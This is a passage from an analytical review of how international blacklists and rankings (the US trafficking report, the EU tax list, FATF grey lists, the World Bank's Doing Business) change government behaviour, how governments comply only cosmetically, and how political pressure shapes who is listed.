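Money seems to have played a small part. American law has linked the grades to foreign aid since 2004, but because of waivers and existing sanctions, a bad grade rarely reduced a country's aid. Inclusion in the report was associated with faster criminalisation even among countries that received no American aid, and countries that passed a law got no extra aid afterwards. When Pakistan came off the watch list, its Interior Ministry issued a press release that credited the minister by name and said the upgrade had improved the country's standing in the world. The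 ministry evidently cared about the grade itself, or thought that Pakistanis did.

### How far to trust the trafficking result

The comparison between countries inside and outside the report is the less reliable part of the study. Until 2009 the State Department covered a country only if it had reliable information that the country had a significant problem, defined as more than 100 cases. Countries outside the report therefore tended to have less trafficking, or less known trafficking, and so less reason to pass a law. Kelley and Simmons control for missing information. They also tried controlling for the severity of each country's problem, but those models violated an assumption of the method, and the main estimates leave severity out. Because they relied partly on the State Department's reports to identify which countries had passed laws, they may also have been more likely to notice laws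 in countries the department covered.

These objections are weaker against the watch-list result, because the State Department was examining both Tier 2 and watch-list countries. The countries it shamed were more corrupt and less democratic than others, which should have made new laws less likely. But they were also more likely to have ratified the UN's 2000 protocol on trafficking, which obliges governments to criminalise it, and they had more campaign groups working on the issue. The models control for ratification, and some also control for the number of groups.

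Kelley and Simmons repeated the analysis without EU members, which had to criminalise trafficking under EU law, and again without the first four years of reports. They also dropped countries that had always been in Tier 1 or always in Tier 3, to focus on those that might plausibly have changed tier. The main results held each time. They concede that such statistics cannot prove causation, but the watch list probably did speed up legislation, and it may often have hastened laws that were already in progress. The State Department apparently demoted Jordan to hurry along a bill that officials had long been working on.

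### A cut-off in the EU's tax list

The trafficking study relies on controls to make graded and ungraded countries comparable. The EU's list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions allows a better test, because officials used a numerical score to decide whom to review. *Does the threat of being blacklisted change behavior?* (Collin, 2020), by one of the economists who studied SWIFT payments, uses that score in a regression discontinuity design.

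In September 2016 the European Commission ranked 160 jurisdictions outside the EU on their economic ties with the EU, the scale of their financial activity and their stability, which makes a place more attractive for putting money. It converted each rank to a percentage, so ranking eighth out of 130 jurisdictions gave a score of 6.15, and a lower score meant a higher priority. To qualify for review, a jurisdiction had to score below 60 for economic ties, below 40 for financial activity and below 70 for stability.

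Collin needed a single number for how close each jurisdiction came. For those that failed to qualify, he added up the amounts by which they exceeded each cut-off:

distance = max(ties − 60, 0) + max(finance − 40, 0) + max(stability − 70, 0).

A jurisdiction with scores of 50, 50 and 80 is below the first cut-off and 10 points above each of the others, so its distance is 20. For a jurisdiction that did qualify, the distance is the gap to its nearest cut-off. This measure treats a point of stability as equal to a point of financial activity, which Collin admits is a strong assumption, so he repeated the analysis with the stability score alone.

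The EU exempted the least developed countries, a few neighbours with which it already had transparency agreements, and its own members. A country that crossed the threshold was therefore more likely to be reviewed, but not certain to be, and Collin adjusts for this using the division described earlier for FATF's thresholds. Governments could do little to manipulate their scores, which were based on several years of trade, investment and governance data and depended on how other countries ranked.

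The EU reviewed the selected jurisdictions in 2017 and wrote to those with faults, asking them to promise improvements. In December it published a blacklist of 17 jurisdictions and a grey list of 47 that had made promises. Crossing the line raised the chance of being on either list by 60 to 75 percentage points. But whether a jurisdiction was listed, and on which list, depended largely on its answer to the EU's letter. Collin's estimates therefore measure the effect of the whole process, including the private letters and the threat of listing, and cannot isolate the effect of publication.

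### What the EU's list changed

| Outcome | Effect of selection, in percentage points | Distinguishable from zero? |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewed for harmful tax regimes, with none remaining | 68 to 90 | Yes |
| Joined the OECD's Inclusive Framework | 70 to 100 | Yes |
| Good rating for exchanging tax information on request | 84 to 91 | Yes, but not in the stability-only comparison |
| Average of all transparency reforms | 20 to 48 | No |
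| Average of reforms against profit shifting | 14 to 36 | No |

The first result is weaker evidence of reform than it looks. A harmful tax regime is a set of special rules that lets companies book profits where they do little real business. Collin counted a jurisdiction as a success only if the EU or the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries that writes many international tax rules, had reviewed it and no harmful regime remained. Unreviewed jurisdictions counted as failures, even if they had no such regime. Selection by the EU led directly to reviews, so it would have raised this measure even if no government had changed its rules. When Collin looked separately at whether selected jurisdictions had abolished or amended a harmful regime, the estimates were positive but mostly too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

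This also makes it hard to assess the Commission's claim that its listing requirements eliminated more than 120 harmful regimes worldwide. Jurisdictions that the EU ignored may have been scrapping similar regimes at the same time, but nobody counted those regimes.

The evidence is stronger for an effect on membership of the Inclusive Framework, a forum whose members commit to four minimum standards against profit shifting, such as making multinational companies report their profits and taxes country by country. A simpler comparison of all selected and unselected jurisdictions over time gives an effect of about 30 percentage points, which is smaller than the regression discontinuity estimate. Even this smaller effect would mean that roughly 17 jurisdictions joined because of the EU, making the forum about 15 per cent larger.

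The increase was already large by the summer of 2017, several months before the EU published either list. Even jurisdictions that the EU reviewed but did not list in December were 17 points more likely to join than those it had never selected. The difference was 34 points for grey-listed jurisdictions and 44 for blacklisted ones. These groups differ in other ways, so the figures are only suggestive, but the timing shows that the review and the threat of exposure were enough to prompt governments to act.

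Joining the forum may have led to further reform, because members have to submit to OECD reviews of their tax regimes. Collin notes that these reviews had led to changes in about 1.3 regimes per member. At that rate, 17 extra members would mean about 22 more reformed regimes. This assumes that jurisdictions which joined under pressure had as many harmful regimes as the average member, and that they would have kept those regimes if they had not joined.

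Collin could easily have missed moderate effects on the other outcomes. His comparisons effectively use only 40 to 80 jurisdictions, and he calculates that he could reliably detect an average effect only if it reached about 50 to 65 percentage points. The results therefore rule out sweeping changes to tax rules in borderline jurisdictions, but not smaller, useful ones. They are also weak evidence about major financial centres far from the cut-offs, which may have had more to lose.

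By February 2020 the EU had removed so many jurisdictions from its grey list for meeting their targets that crossing the original threshold for review no longer predicted being listed. These removals alone are weak evidence that the process worked, because the reviewed jurisdictions were not clearly ahead of similar unreviewed ones on either transparency or profit shifting. A likely explanation is that the unreviewed jurisdictions were also reforming, under pressure from the OECD and their trading partners.

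Collin returned to the question in *The Impact of Tax Blacklisting* (2023), using data for four years after the list began. He again found only limited improvements in how jurisdictions governed tax. He also found no clear effect on offshore wealth or profit shifting, the problems the list was meant to reduce. The main reason was that the EU had not targeted most of the places where this money sits, so his results leave open what would happen if a listing body targeted the largest havens. The choice of targets is a weaker explanation for the limited improvements in governance, because those results concern jurisdictions that the EU did target.

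The EU's list may have influenced the OECD more than the tax havens. Arel-Bundock, Crasnic and colleagues interviewed officials and campaigners for *The EU and the Politics of Blacklisting Tax Havens* (2023), and one national official told them that the OECD had adopted the EU's broader criteria. When the EU published its list, the OECD's blacklist was based only on transparency and contained only Trinidad and Tobago. Collin's data partly fit this account, since selection by the EU raised the chance of an OECD review at least as much as the chance of an EU review.

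### Stigma, sanctions and legitimacy

Collin gives several reasons for the EU's modest results. Member states were slow to introduce the penalties they had promised for blacklisted jurisdictions, and some kept their own lists. The Dutch list included 15 jurisdictions that the EU's did not. A tax haven could reasonably doubt that being listed would have serious consequences.

Eggenberger (2018), in *When is blacklisting effective?*, compares FATF and OECD blacklists from 2000 to 2009 to see how much such threats matter. She argues that a blacklist's effectiveness depends on the stigma of the accusation, the sanctions that come with it, and the list's legitimacy, which is roughly whether people accept that the listing body has the right to judge and does so fairly.

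Her main cases are Liechtenstein and the Pacific island state of Nauru. FATF blacklisted Liechtenstein for facilitating money laundering, with a credible threat of severe sanctions, and the government gave in quickly. The OECD accused it of harmful tax practices and threatened no sanctions, and this time Liechtenstein was slower and more combative, as Eggenberger and Patrick Emmenegger explain in IFC Review's *How Credible Are Tax Haven Blacklists?*

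Both disputes involved the same small country, Liechtenstein, which rules out many rival explanations. But FATF's accusation was more shameful and its threat more serious, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of stigma from that of sanctions. The OECD was arguably also asking Liechtenstein to give up more. A financial centre can outlaw money laundering and keep most of its customers, but favourable tax treatment may be the reason they came.

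Nauru was slow to respond to both organisations until the United States used new powers under the PATRIOT Act to penalise it. It had carried the stigma of money laundering all along, so the sanctions seem to have made the difference. The case is limited evidence, because Nauru is a tiny state and the United States was deliberately making an example of it.

Legitimacy seems to matter least when a list is backed by the threat of sanctions. Critics called both the FATF and OECD lists unfair, but this hurt the OECD more because it had to rely on persuasion. Eggenberger and Emmenegger conclude that even a list widely seen as illegitimate will work if it combines a shameful accusation with the threat of painful sanctions.

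The State Department rarely penalised governments over its trafficking reports, but they passed laws anyway, which suggests that sanctions are not always necessary. Few governments want to defend human trafficking in public, and a law against it may require the people in power to give up very little. The EU, by contrast, was asking tax havens to give up a source of income over practices that many of their citizens may not have considered wrong. If this explanation is right, a weakly enforced list can bring about reforms that require a government to give up little, but will probably not bring about those that require it to give up a lot. That fits the cases, although no study has varied how much governments are asked to give up while holding the threat constant.

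### Whether a listing moves voters

Arel-Bundock and colleagues tested appeals to reputation and to sanctions separately in a survey of 1,200 people in Switzerland in February 2022. Switzerland had been on the EU's grey list from December 2017 to October 2019. All respondents read that many politicians and activists had asked the EU to put the country on its tax blacklist. A third read nothing more. Another third also read that being listed with countries like Panama would hurt Switzerland's international reputation, and the rest also read that a listing would expose multinational companies there to major economic sanctions. Respondents then rated, from 0 to 10, their agreement that the government should end its remaining tax benefits for international businesses to avoid the list.

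The reputation message raised support by 0.79 points and the sanctions message by 0.71. Each effect is about a fifth of a standard deviation, which the researchers call modest. The effects are too close, and the margins of error too wide, to tell which message worked better. A warning about reputation may therefore be as persuasive as a warning about money, at least among Swiss voters.

However, the experiment measures the effect of being told that a listing would do harm, not the effect of the listing itself, because the comparison group had also read about a possible listing. In a real dispute, the government and the banks would be telling voters that the list was unfair, which could weaken or even reverse the effect. The survey also recorded opinions moments after people read the message, so it does not show whether those opinions would last until the next election. Nor does it show whether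 people cared enough about corporate tax for it to affect their vote.

### From new laws to enforcement

Governments respond to lists most reliably with one-off acts that outsiders can easily check, such as passing a law, joining a forum or agreeing to a review. The easiest of these acts is making a promise. In defending the EU's list in IFC Review, the Commission official Valère Moutarlier cited the number of countries that had made high-level political commitments as proof that the list was credible.

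Enforcement is harder to obtain than a new law because it takes trained staff and money every year and is harder for a listing body to observe. Some governments could not enforce the rules even if they wanted to, so the threat of a listing could get them to sign an agreement that they lacked the means to carry out. An OECD official told Arel-Bundock and colleagues that it had been a mistake to demand automatic exchange of tax information from developing countries such as Namibia and Mongolia.

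There is little evidence on enforcement, but not all of it is negative. The rating for exchanging tax information on request rose sharply in one of Collin's two comparisons, and that rating measures whether a tax authority actually implements the standard. Lee and colleagues found that FATF's evaluations led authorities to detect more money laundering, though being evaluated is different from being listed. A new law can also be a necessary first step, since prosecutors cannot charge anyone for conduct that is still legal. Kelley and Simmons cite research suggesting that strict law enforcement makes trafficking routes between countries less likely, so the laws that followed the American reports may have protected people where police enforced them. Their own study covers only whether countries passed the laws.

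Research on FATF's lists has the same gap. In *Demystifying the Financial Action Task Force*, a review of Morse's book, Zerden (2022) regrets that the book does not examine whether the standards and the list reduce money laundering or terrorist financing, and adds that Morse calls this a crucial question for further study. We have fairly good evidence that lists speed up legislation, some evidence that they bring countries under outside review, and very little on whether police, prosecutors and tax inspectors then behave differently. A government that wants to get off a list has good reason to concentrate on what the listing body can check.

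## How listed parties satisfy the list without changing their conduct

A government or company can satisfy a listing body in at least four ways without giving up the conduct that put it on the list. It can pass laws and not enforce them, improve only the items that count towards its score, move the activity to a place or company name that isn't on the list, or press the assessors to change the score.

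### Laws without enforcement

The clearest form of cosmetic compliance is a law that nobody enforces. Azinge-Egbiri, Malala and Masciandaro (2024) argue in *Do Things Fall Apart?* that FATF's lists sometimes produce such laws in developing countries. They describe a "stigma paradox" in which listing is supposed to shame governments into reform, but some comply only superficially to get off the list.

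A country's removal from a blacklist may not mean that its conduct has changed. FATF's first blacklist had 15 names in 2000 and 19 a year later, but by October 2006 it was empty. Unger and Ferwerda (2008), in *Regulating Money Laundering and Tax Havens*, doubted that money laundering had ended worldwide, and asked whether countries had achieved only "compliance in the books". Some tax havens did even less to satisfy the OECD. Six jurisdictions, including the Cayman Islands and Bermuda, two of the most important offshore financial centres, stayed off its 2000 list by promising in advance to change their laws.

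Evaluators find it hard to tell whether a country enforces its laws. About 96 per cent of states comply or largely comply with FATF's requirement to make money laundering a crime, according to Nershi's *Studies in the Political Economy of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation* (2021), so a good rating on this requirement barely distinguishes one country from another. Nershi tested enforcement more directly with transactions from cryptocurrency exchanges, where customers trade digital currency for ordinary money. One of her methods, bunching estimation, detects unusual clusters of trades around particular amounts, such as those just below the threshold for legal checks. She found that countries differed in how strictly they enforced a new law on cryptocurrency, and concluded that existing evaluations measure enforcement poorly. Her evidence comes from one new law in a young industry, and evaluators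 may do better with banks, which regulators have inspected for decades.

A government may pass a law in good faith and still not enforce it. The poorest countries are the most likely to be grey-listed, and their governments have to weigh FATF's demands against food, health and basic security, as the London security think tank RUSI points out in *The FATF Gains Momentum in Breaking Africa's Cycle of Grey Listing*.

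Hasty compliance can also do harm. Just Security, a law and policy journal, describes "grey list induced panic", in which governments, banks and donors overreact to a listing. Critics there say misapplied FATF standards have led to civil society groups being suppressed and excluded from banking.

### Reforming to the score

The best-documented case of governments trying to raise a score is the World Bank's *Doing Business* report, which ranked countries by how easy their rules made it to run a small or medium-sized company. A low rank embarrassed governments much as a blacklisting would, although the report was a scorecard. The Bank also used the report to justify, design or monitor 681 lending projects worth $15.5 billion, according to an internal count cited in a 2021 review by outside economists, also titled *Doing Business* (Alfaro, Auerbach and colleagues).

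The World Bank's Ease of Doing Business ranking measured rules more than practice. Experts estimated how much time and money an imaginary company would spend if it obeyed every regulation, even where real companies ignored them. A government could therefore gain points by amending a rule that nobody followed. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019) cites a comparison with surveys of real companies, which found little connection between the ranking and the companies' experience. Some companies in countries ranked poorly for construction permits got their permits faster than companies in better-ranked countries.

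Governments nevertheless set targets for their rank. Indonesia's president wanted to move from 109th to 40th, and Russia's wanted to go from 120th to 20th. Within a year of the first published ranking, leaders from Algeria, Malawi, Mali and elsewhere had asked the Bank how to improve their standing, rather than for general advice on regulation. By 2015 more than 50 countries had reform committees that used the Bank's indicators. Doshi and colleagues compared them with the rest:

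| | Countries with a committee | Countries without |
|---|---|---|
| Reforms per year, 2007–2014 | 2.7 | 1.2 |
| Change in rank, 2007–2014 | Up 11 places | Down 13 places |
| Places gained per reform | 1.03 | 0.55 |

Doshi and colleagues read the last row as evidence that the committees chose reforms strategically, to rise as many places as possible for their effort. This is plausible, but a minor amendment and a complete overhaul each count as one reform, so the committees may have made bigger reforms. Governments that cared most about the ranking were also the most likely to set up a committee, and nobody recorded when each committee began. The comparison is stronger evidence that governments worked to improve their ranking than that their reforms were empty.

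Alfaro and colleagues report that some governments adjusted minor technical points that could raise their rank with little effort, and that others rejected sound advice from the Bank's own experts because following it would have hurt their score. Officials at the Bank and the International Monetary Fund told the reviewers that this happened particularly with taxes. The ranking rewarded low taxes, which gave governments that needed revenue a reason not to raise them.

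### How a threshold rewards the cheapest repair

A cut-off can make the least useful reform the most attractive. Suppose a listing body reviews every country that has 15 or more bad ratings, and uses no other test. An imaginary country has 16, so it must improve two. Its finance ministry has four options, with invented figures:

| Reform | Cost | Ratings improved | Laundering prevented per year |
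|---|---|---|---|
| Amend the law on declaring cash at the border | $0.1 million | 1 | $1 million |
| Publish guidance for charities | $0.2 million | 1 | None |
| Verify the register of company owners | $6 million | 1 | $90 million |
| Hire and train financial investigators | $10 million | 0 | $200 million |

The ministry can escape review for $300,000 by choosing the first two options, which together prevent $1 million of laundering a year. Hiring the investigators would prevent $20 of laundering for every dollar spent, more than any other option, but would leave the country with 16 bad ratings. Verifying the register would improve one rating, but the border amendment would do the same at a sixtieth of the cost. Improving two ratings brings the country down to 14 bad ones, which is few enough to escape review, so improving a third has no further benefit for the country.

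FATF has several routes to referral, which makes its thresholds harder to satisfy without changing conduct. But each extra test helps only if it measures something a government cannot easily improve on paper.

### Moving to an unlisted place or name

A blacklist of countries may also fail because the activity moves elsewhere, even if every listed government reforms. When port inspectors publish lists of flags with poor safety records, shipowners can register the same ships in another country. A money launderer needs only a company in an unlisted country, and firms in rich countries are often willing to supply one.

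Michael Findley, Daniel Nielson and Jason Sharman posed as customers who wanted anonymous shell companies, which exist on paper and can hide who owns an asset. They recorded whether the firms that set up such companies asked for the identity documents that international standards require. Nershi, who cites the experiment, gives compliance rates of 30 per cent in the United States and 52 per cent in the United Kingdom, which put these wealthy countries among the least compliant. Firms in tax havens generally complied more often. A launderer driven out of a listed haven could therefore have found laxer checks in the United States or the United Kingdom, which both help run FATF.

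The tax lists had similar gaps. Unger and Ferwerda cite research that identified the Netherlands as the leading tax haven for American companies, although it appeared on none of the national tax blacklists that two other researchers examined.

These findings show that launderers and tax avoiders had other places to go, but not that a listing made them move. Establishing that would require following the same owners or money before and after a listing, which is difficult because shell companies are designed to hide their owners. The risk of evasion is probably greater for lists of companies than for lists of countries, because a blacklisted company can transfer its staff and contracts to a newly registered one, which a country such as Nigeria cannot do.

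### Pressing the assessor

In 2017 the World Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and it expected China to play a key role. China had ranked 78th in the previous *Doing Business* report, and from May its officials complained to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and others that the ranking did not reflect China's reforms. The draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th because, although its score had improved, countries ranked near it had improved more.

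The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to investigate what happened next. *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021) draws on 80,000 documents and interviews with more than three dozen current and former employees. The day after the Doing Business team had approved its report for printing, Kim's aides asked it to recalculate China's score with Hong Kong's data included, which would have lifted China to 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, took over and rejected this for political reasons. Staff then considered using the higher of Beijing's and Shanghai's scores instead of their average, but that method would have raised other countries too.

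Simeon Djankov, a founder of the report who was advising Georgieva, then worked with the team's leaders to find entries that were open to reasonable doubt and could be changed with the "least damage" to other data. They changed three, on starting a business, legal rights in borrowing, and paying taxes. China's score rose by nearly one point, which moved it up seven places to 78th, the same rank as the year before.

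The investigators found no proof that Kim had directly ordered improper changes. Georgieva told Devex that she fundamentally disagreed with the findings about her role (*World Bank scraps Doing Business rankings due to data irregularities*). Djankov denied any part in revising the report, but the investigators did not believe him, partly because emails showed that he had approved it for publication. The investigators stressed that they were not accusing Chinese officials of anything improper, since governments often complained about their ranks. China apparently did not need to bribe or threaten anyone, because the Bank had its own reasons to please it.

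By the 2020 edition, Djankov was running the department that produced the report. He told the team to find a way to remove Jordan from the top of a list of the most improved countries. Staff checked Jordan's data and found it correct, so they raised Saudi Arabia's score to try to move it ahead of Jordan. Saudi Arabia had complained about its previous result and was paying the Bank for advice, partly on subjects the ranking covered. The investigators thought the change was probably meant to reward Saudi Arabia for its importance to the Bank, including these contracts.

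Djankov also had the team withhold credit for three reforms in Azerbaijan, which lost nearly two points and its place on the same list as a result. He said he suspected that the government had influenced the local experts who supplied the data. The team's audit had confirmed most of the reforms, but the investigators did not assess the accuracy of the data. An assessor who suspects gaming may be right, but if he can overrule the evidence, he can also punish a country he dislikes.

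Staff went along with the changes mainly because they feared for their jobs. An internal audit reported that management had pressured nine of 15 staff to manipulate data, according to BusinessWorld. Staff raised their concerns with the department's managers only after Djankov had left. The World Bank paused the report after learning of the irregularities in June 2020. On 16 September 2021 it ended the series and released WilmerHale's findings, according to its own evaluators in *The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*.

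Alfaro and colleagues had recommended something less drastic: that the Bank overhaul the data and keep publishing them, but without an overall score or ranking, which they thought invited interference. By May 2022 the Bank had drafted plans for a successor, according to Forum New Economy's *Rethinking the World Bank's Doing Business Index* (2022).

### Whether cosmetic compliance becomes real

Defenders of lists can reply that even a reform made for show can lead to real change. An agency set up to satisfy a listing body has staff, a budget and an interest in proving its worth, and may start doing its job properly. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group found some support for this. Many governments created agencies to coordinate their *Doing Business* reforms, and in several countries these agencies later pursued broader or deeper reforms that did not count towards the country's score.

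Nigeria's longer record makes it a harder test. FATF blacklisted the country in 2001, and the effort to get off the list led it to create the Nigerian Financial Intelligence Unit, according to Condia's *Nigeria no longer on the FATF list*. FATF removed Nigeria in 2006, monitored it again from 2009 to 2013, and grey-listed it in 2023. Olaoye's thesis on Nigeria, *Cosmetic versus substantive compliance with the global anti-money laundering and terrorism financing*, concluded that money laundering remained endemic there despite laws that looked robust.

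FATF had become stricter by the time Nigeria returned to the list, so the return doesn't prove that the first reforms were empty. The original criteria mostly covered gaps in the rules, such as banking secrecy, but by 2023 FATF also graded whether the rules worked. The intelligence unit also survived, and Mondaq's *Nigeria Exits FATF Grey List* cites better coordination between it, the central bank and the financial crimes agency among the changes that preceded Nigeria's removal in October 2025.

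In July 2025, Azinge-Egbiri's *Strengthening Nigeria's anti-money laundering framework* reported that investigations and prosecutions had not led to a corresponding number of convictions. Judges decided similar cases inconsistently, and many law firms had no formal policy for screening clients or reporting suspicious activity. A month later, FATF's reviewers visited and confirmed progress on all 19 items in Nigeria's plan. Both accounts can be true, because a country can complete a plan before its courts work well.

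Nigeria's case therefore only partly supports the defenders' reply. The agency became permanent, but after more than 20 years enforcement was still weak when it came to imprisoning criminals. It is also impossible to tell how much of the later progress came from the agency and how much from FATF's two further rounds of pressure.

### Designing a list that is harder to game

The case for the following features rests mainly on how past lists failed, because researchers have not run competing designs side by side.

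A listing body can test outcomes instead of laws. Alfaro and colleagues wanted the World Bank to survey a representative sample of real businesses about how long permits took and what they cost. A government could not improve those answers by amending a rule that everyone ignored. Nershi's cryptocurrency data provide a similar check on financial regulation. But governments don't fully control outcomes, and officials can distort these measures too. If FATF scored convictions, prosecutors might pursue small, easy cases instead of large launderers.

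Unannounced checks give the assessed party no chance to prepare. FATF's reviewers arrange their visits with the government, but a firm that sells shell companies cannot tell a researcher's email from a customer's. These checks are also cheap enough to repeat across many countries, including unlisted ones. They work best for services that anyone can request, and would reveal little about whether courts convict launderers.

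Changing the indicators makes them harder to prepare for, but it also makes scores harder to compare from year to year, including in indexes that grade AI companies. It can also give assessors a new way to cheat. Djankov brought forward a change in how the Bank scored the protection of minority investors after learning that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. Staff said this broke the Bank's policy of announcing such changes a year ahead, but none could produce a written rule. A listing body could avoid both problems by publishing a large pool of questions and drawing some at random each year, so that neither governments nor its own staff could choose them.

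The Bank also limited the reward for extreme scores. It set a floor on the tax measure, so that countries gained nothing from rates below it, and stopped rewarding minimum wages below $1.25 a day. These limits prevented a race to the bottom on the items they covered, but a government could still look for easy points on other items.

None of this helps if the assessors can change the answers. Machen and colleagues recommended written procedures, regular outside audits and keeping draft rankings within the team until the report was final. Kim's office had received China's draft rank five days before the team approved the report, which gave his aides time to intervene. Bloomberg (2021) reported that the outside economists also urged the Bank to stop selling governments advice on improving their rank, which they called "an apparent conflict of interest".

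## Political choices about who is listed, and shaming that backfires

Most listing bodies answer to governments, which have allies to protect and rivals to hurt. These bodies can therefore leave a powerful offender off a list, remove a party under pressure, or list a party to punish it for an unrelated quarrel. Critics call all three political, but omissions are easier to prove because anyone can compare a missing name with the published criteria. Proving the other two requires evidence of motive, which officials rarely admit.

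### Powerful offenders left off

The EU's list of uncooperative tax jurisdictions covers only places outside the EU. Shortly before the first list came out in December 2017, *Paradise lost* (Lips and Cobham, 2017) applied the EU's criteria to member states as well. Six failed: Cyprus, Ireland, Luxembourg, Malta, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom, then still a member. Sixty jurisdictions outside the EU also failed, and Lips and Cobham thought 41 of them belonged on the list. They admit that some of these assessments are subjective, because only the EU's own working group could see the data on harmful tax regimes. Cobham works for the Tax Justice Network, which campaigns against tax havens.

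However, the EU's own legislature made much the same complaint. The European Parliament's *Reforming the EU list of tax havens* (2021) noted that one member state was rated only "partially compliant" for exchanging tax information, which puts countries outside the EU on the list. It also said that the listed jurisdictions accounted for less than 2 per cent of governments' lost tax revenue worldwide. Members passed the resolution by 587 votes to 50, according to the press release *EU tax haven blacklist is not catching the worst offenders*.

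The EU can take legal action against its own members, which it could argue is a stronger tool than a blacklist. In 2016, for example, the Commission ruled that Ireland had given Apple illegal tax benefits. But such cases concern favours to particular companies, so they do little about a tax system that attracts foreign profits with generous terms for every company.

The United States escaped through the wording of the criteria. The EU's transparency test had three parts:

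- automatic exchange of bank-account information under an OECD scheme, the Common Reporting Standard;
- a good rating for answering other countries' requests for information;
- membership of a multilateral tax convention, or enough treaties to cover every EU member.

The United States has not joined the Common Reporting Standard. Its own law makes foreign banks report on their American customers, but it gives other countries much less information in return. Until 2019, a country could pass without joining the standard if it met the other two parts of the three-part test, as the United States did. After that, the first part was to depend on a rating from an OECD-based body, which Lips and Cobham expected to be lenient towards such an important member. The Tax Justice Network found a similar gap in the OECD's own blacklist criteria. A country failed one test only if it had promised to adopt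 the standard and had not done so, and the United States had never made that promise.

The EU has since concluded that the United States meets its conditions, according to Simmons & Simmons' *EU list of non-cooperative jurisdictions for tax purposes updated* (2026). The blacklist of 9 October 2026 has eight jurisdictions: three American territories (American Samoa, Guam and the US Virgin Islands), two British territories (Anguilla and the Turks and Caicos Islands), Palau, Vanuatu and Russia. Russia is the only large economy on the list, and it has poor relations with the EU.

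Some tax evaders may already have moved money to the United States. Lips and Cobham cite research that found a significant rise in foreign bank deposits there and attributed it to the one-sided American law.

A listing body can also spare a country by not enforcing its own demands. In February 2026 the Council of the EU, where member governments decide who is listed, again told Turkey to exchange tax information automatically with every member state. It cited ten earlier sets of conclusions, going back to February 2021. Turkey was still not exchanging information with one member, presumably Cyprus, whose government it does not recognise. Turkey was still on the grey list in October.

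### Parties removed under pressure

In July 2015 the US State Department raised Malaysia and Cuba from Tier 3, the bottom grade in its human trafficking report, to the watch list. The timing looked suspicious. Congress had just barred Tier 3 countries from certain trade negotiations. Mother Jones' *State Department Officials Overruled Their Own Human Trafficking Experts* (2015) explains that a Tier 3 grade would have kept Malaysia out of the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a 12-country trade deal that the Obama administration wanted. Cuba was upgraded a week after it restored diplomatic relations with the United States, according to GBH's *Malaysia, Cuba Taken Off U.S. Human Trafficking Blacklist* (2015).

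Explaining the department's decision, Under-secretary Sarah Sewall said Malaysia had begun to improve its laws and its protection of victims, and had increased investigations and prosecutions (MPR News, *Malaysia, Cuba taken off U.S. human trafficking blacklist*, 2015). *A Call to Review Evaluation Methods in the Trafficking in Persons Report* (Enos, 2015) adds that prosecutions had risen by nearly 60 per cent. The mass graves that appalled many critics of the upgrade were discovered in Malaysia that year, after the reporting period had ended in March.

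But the department's own trafficking analysts had seen no improvement in Malaysia or Cuba, according to *US watered down trafficking report*, a Reuters investigation carried by the Daily Star and based on more than a dozen sources. The sources said the analysts had disputed the grades of 17 countries with the department's diplomats. The analysts lost 14 of these disputes, although they usually won more than half. If each dispute had been a coin toss, they would have lost at least 14 less than once in 100 years. That figure is only a rough guide, because the disputes were not independent and diplomats may know things about a country that analysts miss. The department denied that politics had affected the grades, but the best explanation is that diplomats protected countries the administration needed.

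Congress meant the trade ban to make Tier 3 a harsher penalty, but the ban also gave American diplomats a strong reason to keep Malaysia off Tier 3, whatever the analysts had found. A harsher penalty can therefore make listing decisions less honest when it would also hurt the listing body or the government behind it.

Congress later tried to limit the department's discretion. In 2019 it cut the maximum continuous stay on the watch list from four years to three and required the department to explain changes in a country's grade, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The State Department’s Trafficking in Persons Report*. Cuba returned to Tier 3 that year after four years on the watch list. Nunez (2026) reports in *U.S. Human Trafficking Report Highlights Cuban Recruitment for Mercenary Roles in Ukraine* that Cuba was still on Tier 3 in October 2026. Its relations with Washington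 had worsened by 2019, so the time limit may not be the only reason for the downgrade.

The clearest admission of political pressure over a blacklist comes from the United Nations. Each year the secretary-general lists armed forces and groups that kill, maim or recruit children in war, or attack their schools and hospitals. In June 2016 Ban Ki-moon listed the Saudi-led coalition fighting in Yemen, blaming it for 60 per cent of the country's child casualties in 2015, including 510 deaths. Saudi Arabia protested, and within days Ban removed the coalition pending a review. He then said publicly that he had been warned countries might stop funding UN programmes, and that he had to consider the millions of other children who would suffer if they did. Saudi Arabia denied making threats.

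Ban left the casualty figures in the report and said he stood by them, so the coalition's conduct had not changed between listing and removal. His successor, António Guterres, listed the coalition again in 2017, but in a new, milder section for parties taking steps to protect children. He removed it in 2020, citing a sustained fall in child casualties from air strikes. Human rights groups objected that the coalition was still killing children.

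### Parties listed as punishment

Pakistan has long argued that FATF grey-listed it for political reasons. The United States and Britain led the push to list it in February 2018, a month after President Trump suspended security aid to Pakistan for allegedly sheltering militants fighting in Afghanistan. China and Saudi Arabia at first resisted, then gave way, and the listing took effect in June. India, Pakistan's main rival, co-chaired the regional group that reviewed its progress. In June 2021 FATF kept Pakistan on the list although it had completed 26 of the 27 items in its plan. The next month India's foreign minister, Subrahmanyam Jaishankar, told party colleagues that Pakistan was on the list because of India's efforts. Pakistan's foreign ministry said his remark proved its point.

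The case for listing Pakistan rests on what assessors found. In 2019 FATF's regional body for Asia and the Pacific published an evaluation that gave Pakistan poor ratings on 30 of 40 technical standards, when 20 poor ratings were enough for referral. The evaluation also rated effectiveness as low on ten of 11 outcomes. Hafiz Saeed, the founder of the group that India and the United States blame for the 2008 Mumbai attacks, had lived openly in Pakistan for years. A Pakistani court convicted him of financing terrorism in February 2020, days before a FATF meeting. Under FATF's rules, one unfinished item was also enough to keep Pakistan on the list.

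Both sides are partly right. Rivalry probably influenced when FATF took up the case and how hard some members pushed, but Pakistan's controls were bad enough to justify a listing on their own. FATF also removed Pakistan from the list in October 2022, after it had completed its original plan and a second, shorter one, even though its relations with India had not improved. This is evidence that the listing was not purely a punishment.

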